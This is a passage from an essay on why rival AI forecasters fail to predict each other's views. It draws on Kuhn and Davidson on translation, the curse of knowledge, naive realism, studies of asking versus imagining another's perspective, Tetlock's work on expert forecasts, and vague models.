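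Readers can still learn phlogiston theory and use it. Suppose a chemist heats the powder left by a burnt metal together with charcoal. On this theory, charcoal must be rich in phlogiston because it burns away almost completely. The powder is the metal without its phlogiston, so the charcoal should turn it back into metal. For many metals it does, as smelters had known for centuries. A reader can follow this reasoning, and so operate the phlogiston model, without translating it into modern chemistry or believing it.

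Kuhn came to insist that translating a theory differs from learning its language. A translator needs an equivalent expression in her own language, but a learner doesn't. He thought a person with enough imagination and effort can understand anything said in another language, but may have to become bilingual to do it. Collins learned gravitational-wave physics in much this way.

### Davidson's objection

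In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argued against the idea that people can organise experience in radically different ways. He held that two people would have different conceptual schemes only if neither could translate the other's language, and he asked how anyone could find that out. To treat a stranger's noises as speech, a listener has to work out what some of them mean, which requires assuming that the stranger is right about most ordinary things. A listener who can translate nothing has no reason to think the noises are a language, let alone a rival scheme. If she can translate most of it, they already share most of their beliefs, and she can describe the rest as an ordinary disagreement about facts. Davidson added that Kuhn himself had explained old theories well in modern English.

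Kuhn replied that Davidson had confused translation with language learning. In Kuhn's view, a historian who explains phlogiston in modern English is teaching readers some old words and then using them. Kuhn also held that only a small group of connected terms cannot be translated, so the rest of the language provides the common ground that Davidson asks for. Philosophers still dispute his examples. In *Translation, history of science, and items not on the menu*, Edward objects to the psychologist Susan Carey's use of phlogiston to show that scientific languages can be untranslatable.

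*Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* argues that even where translation fails, people can compare theories without the shared meanings that translation requires. Priestley and Lavoisier could point to the same jar of gas while describing it differently. They could also weigh a metal before and after burning it. The metal gains weight, which is hard to explain in a theory where burning makes it lose something.

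AI forecasters share nearly all their vocabulary, so Davidson is probably right about most of what they say to each other. But a few groups of terms do seem to change meaning between frameworks, as Kuhn described. Narayanan and Kapoor treat strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so their claim that nobody will develop it in a laboratory nearly follows from their definition. Someone who takes the term to mean "a system that can do everything humans can" will read this as a much stranger claim about engineering. If Kuhn's account explains why rivals mispredict each other, they should do so mostly on questions that use such terms, and long conversations should help them more than a list of definitions. If they mispredict each other just as often on chip prices or unemployment, vocabulary isn't the main problem.

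People can understand each other's every word and still disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one kind of disagreement *methodological* incommensurability, in which scientists choosing between theories weigh accuracy, simplicity and scope differently and have no fixed rule for weighing them. titotal and the "AI 2027" forecasters disagreed in this way about how well a model must fit past data before anyone relies on it. Better translation would not have helped, since titotal could already operate the forecasters' model.

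### The tune in the tapper's head

Someone who reads about phlogiston knows the theory is foreign, but people in conversation may not notice that they have failed to explain themselves. In her Stanford doctoral thesis, *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions*, Newton (1990) used a game to study how people judge what they have communicated. Each "tapper" picked a song from a list of 25 famous ones, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tapped its rhythm on a table while a "listener" tried to name it.

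People who tapped out songs expected listeners to recognise about half of them. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, the listeners named three of the 120 songs (2.5%). Tappers hear the melody in their heads as they tap, and find it very hard to imagine hearing only the taps. Psychologists call this the *curse of knowledge*. People who know something struggle to judge what it is like not to know it.

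The game is an extreme case because the listeners had only the rhythm. The experiment comes from an old thesis that most people know through retellings. But speakers make similar mistakes with ordinary language. When they say an ambiguous sentence such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", they overestimate how often listeners will know who is on the bicycle, and the error is larger between close friends.

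A forecaster who states a general principle has in mind the examples behind it, much as someone tapping out a song hears a melody that listeners can't. When Yudkowsky told Hanson about recursivity, he had been thinking for years about optimisation in evolution, engineering and human thought, and those cases made it obvious to him when the idea applied. Hanson got the idea without most of the cases. Restating a principle more carefully may not supply the missing examples. A forecaster would probably do better to work through several predictions aloud, especially ones that a beginner would get wrong.

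The curse of knowledge would lead forecasters to overestimate how often a rival who has heard their explanation can derive their answers. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters to estimate that rate beforehand. If the estimates are about right and the rivals still fail, the forecasters knew their explanations weren't being understood, and the failures have another cause.

Listeners can be overconfident too. People overrate their grasp of explanations far more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories, and many believe they can explain how a zip works until they have to do it. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that trying to explain one thing can expose people's overconfidence about unrelated things. A forecasting model is also an explanation, so people may honestly believe they understand a rival's model until somebody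 asks them to make a new forecast with it.

### Exaggerated disagreement

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward wrote about *naive realism*, the conviction that one sees the world as it is and that other reasonable people will see it the same way. The introduction to You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript* of an interview with Ross explains that naive realists enter an argument confident that open-minded discussion will quickly narrow the disagreement, but that this confidence seldom lasts. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross says people often conclude that opponents who have heard the truth and still disagree must be biased. The sceptics and the concerned in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, whose estimates barely moved after two months, could have drawn the same conclusion about each other.

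Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, found that people on opposing sides more often overestimate than underestimate how differently other people see things, although a naive realist might be expected to do the reverse. In one of their two studies, 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral students read about the 1986 death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man who was struck by a car in New York's Howard Beach neighbourhood as he fled from a group of white pursuers. The students rated how far they believed various statements about the case, then predicted how liberals and conservatives would rate them. The researchers combined the answers to 12 statements into a scale from 0, the interpretation most hostile to Griffith, to 100, the one most hostile to his pursuers.

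| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ratings | 63.2 | 54.2 | 9 |
| As liberals predicted | 68.9 | 32.3 | 37 |
| As conservatives predicted | 72.9 | 36.8 | 36 |
| As neutral students predicted | 74.1 | 33.3 | 41 |

Everyone predicted a gap about four times too large. Conservatives expected the average conservative to be more biased towards the pursuers than any of the 20 conservatives actually was. The neutral students were no more accurate, so taking sides can't be the only cause of the exaggeration. Students in every group also thought that political ideology had influenced others more than themselves.

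In the other study, students who supported or opposed abortion rights also usually exaggerated their differences. But they slightly underestimated their disagreement about whether tighter laws would lead to more birth control and more adoptions, though these errors were small enough to be due to chance. Robinson and colleagues warn that their samples were small and came from one university. They also couldn't rule out that some students had described a stereotypical conservative when asked to describe the average one. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) later studied affirmative action and again concluded that adversaries were more alike than they thought.

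Psychologists have also documented an opposite error. Krueger (1994) cites more than a hundred studies in which people who had a characteristic estimated that it was more common than people without it did. In an early example, students who admitted more cheating in an exam expected more cheating from others. Both errors can occur in one debate, as when a person projects his own way of reasoning onto a rival but assumes that the rival's conclusions are extreme. This makes naive realism harder to test, because either error can seem to support it after the fact.

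If this explanation is right, AI forecasters will tend to overestimate how far a rival's probabilities are from their own, and readers who take no side in the dispute will also overestimate the gap. Two guesses from the earlier debates lend this some support: Christiano's about Yudkowsky and the Riemann hypothesis, and Yudkowsky's about how certain Hanson was of his own forecast. Two cases prove little, though, and a larger sample in which people guessed too close to their own forecasts would count against the explanation.

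Learning about naive realism may make people more tolerant. Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist* describes experiments in which Europeans who had read about naive realism were more accepting of Moroccan immigrants' cultural differences than people who hadn't. But the experimenters measured attitudes, and a forecaster can become friendlier towards a rival without getting better at predicting what the rival will say.

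### Imagining a view and asking about it

The usual advice to someone who doesn't understand an opponent is to imagine being that person. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley asked 336 people whether this makes judgements of others more accurate, and about 68% said it does. The researchers expected the same when they began. They then ran 25 experiments in which participants tried to judge emotions from faces, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies, or predict the tastes of strangers and spouses. Some participants were told to imagine themselves in the other person's place, and others just did the task.

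Across all 25 experiments, imagining the other person's perspective made people slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary). It often made them rely less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no more accurate. In an earlier experiment by another researcher, married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better by assuming that their spouses agreed with them about everything.

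The final experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner about it. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the questions.

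| What the predictor did first | Average error, in points | Answers exactly right, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 |
| Asked about the even-numbered questions | 1.15 | 7.4 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered questions | 1.21 | 6.4 |
| Asked about all the questions | 0.88 | 8.6 |

People who asked did better but didn't realize it. In every group, people thought on average that they had got between 12 and 15 answers exactly right, and confidence ratings hardly differed between groups. Epley and Eyal's later review, *Through a looking glass, darkly*, also recommends asking, and concludes that taking another's perspective is likely to improve accuracy only in very specific circumstances.

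As Eyal and colleagues point out, everyone in the comparison groups was also trying to work out what someone else thought, so the experiments show only that an instruction to try harder at it adds no accuracy, not that considering other people is useless.

People who had asked about half the questions improved on that half, but on the rest they did no better than people who had asked nothing. The researchers had expected this, because they used questions where knowing a person's answer to one is almost no help in guessing their answer to another. But the answers from a forecasting model should be connected, so someone who learns why Narayanan expects hospitals to change slowly should be able to guess what he expects of law firms.

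For AI forecasting, these findings suggest that people will get better at guessing what gradualists predict if they spend an hour asking gradualists questions, but not if they spend it imagining life as one. Evidence that steelmanning a view alone made people more accurate on unseen questions would count against this. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for live conversations fits the findings, although the couples had a much easier task than forecasters do because they could ask for most of the answers.

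### How experts defend missed forecasts

Asking is less useful if the answer changes after the event. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analyses forecasts that Tetlock collected over about two decades from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small things. Hedgehogs tried to extend their central idea to new cases. They were less accurate than foxes, and especially inaccurate in long-range forecasts within their own specialities.

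When their forecasts failed, some experts said that the conditions for the prediction hadn't been met, that an unforeseeable shock had interfered, that the event had almost happened, or that it would still happen later. Others argued that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to mean much, that unlikely things sometimes happen, or that they had made the right mistake, because the opposite one would have been worse. Hedgehogs used these defences more than foxes did.

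Tetlock also checked whether experts changed their minds as much as their own earlier statements required. He asked them how likely an outcome was if their view was correct, and how likely it was if the main rival view was correct. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her own view. She says the outcome has a 70% chance if she is right and a 20% chance if the rival is right, and it doesn't happen. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to

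(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 60%.

Experts who had been wrong usually changed their beliefs less than this, and the hedgehogs among them much less. However, the 20% is the expert's own estimate of what the rival view implies, and a rival might reject it, so even this test of honesty depends on the expert's ability to operate somebody else's model.

Some of these excuses can be true, since events do sometimes nearly happen and a forecast that is off by a year may still rest on a good model. Tetlock therefore rescored the forecasts in ways that gave experts credit for such defences. The gap between foxes and hedgehogs shrank but did not disappear. His account is weaker where it infers that thinking style causes error, because hedgehogs may also differ from foxes in other ways.

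Each defence also makes a model harder for outsiders to use. If its holder says afterwards that the forecast assumed no regulation, a rival who learned the model earlier has been using a version without that condition. If Tetlock is right, forecasters who reason from one big idea are likely to add more such conditions after they miss. His account would look wrong for AI forecasting if these people lowered their confidence by as much as they had promised in advance. The "AI 2027" forecasters are a partial counterexample. They moved their dates, which resembles the timing defence, but they also published new numbers and described mistakes in their model.

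### When nobody can operate the model

A simpler explanation for the whole problem is that some models are too vague to operate. If a view doesn't imply an answer to a question, an outsider can't derive one from it, however well they understand the view.

People can agree on the wording of a forecast and still mean different things by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the group's leader, later asked his colleagues, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, so no reader could have recovered a single forecast from the report.

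A model can leave a question open without being vague, as long as its holders agree that it is open. Yudkowsky, for example, refuses to predict much about the years before the end, and outsiders could learn to expect that. A model is harder for outsiders to use when its holders claim credit for whatever happens. Suppose they would say after a sudden jump in AI that their model gave it a 90% chance, and would say the same about steady progress had that happened instead. The two probabilities add up to 180%, so anyone who tried to work out the forecast beforehand would have found no consistent number.

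Christiano suspected something like this in 2021. He and Yudkowsky scored the same five years in opposite ways, which gives his suspicion some support. But vagueness can't explain every failure. People misunderstood what the code behind the "AI 2027" timelines assumed, even though it gives the same results to anyone who runs it with the same settings. Cotra also restated most of Narayanan's argument correctly, which would have been difficult if it had been vague.

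A model is probably too vague if people who hold it can't predict each other's answers. The couples experiment suggests adding a step to the test of guessing a rival's probabilities. Some people who share the model and some who reject it would first see half of the holder's answers, with reasons, while comparison groups would see none. If this makes the rivals as accurate as the model's other holders, the rivals had mostly needed to ask the holder for this information. If fellow holders guess well but the rivals still don't, the rivals probably lack the vocabulary or examples needed to use the model. If fellow holders do no better than the rivals, and neither group improves after seeing the answers, the holder's answers probably don't come from the model, and the rivals aren't at fault for guessing badly.
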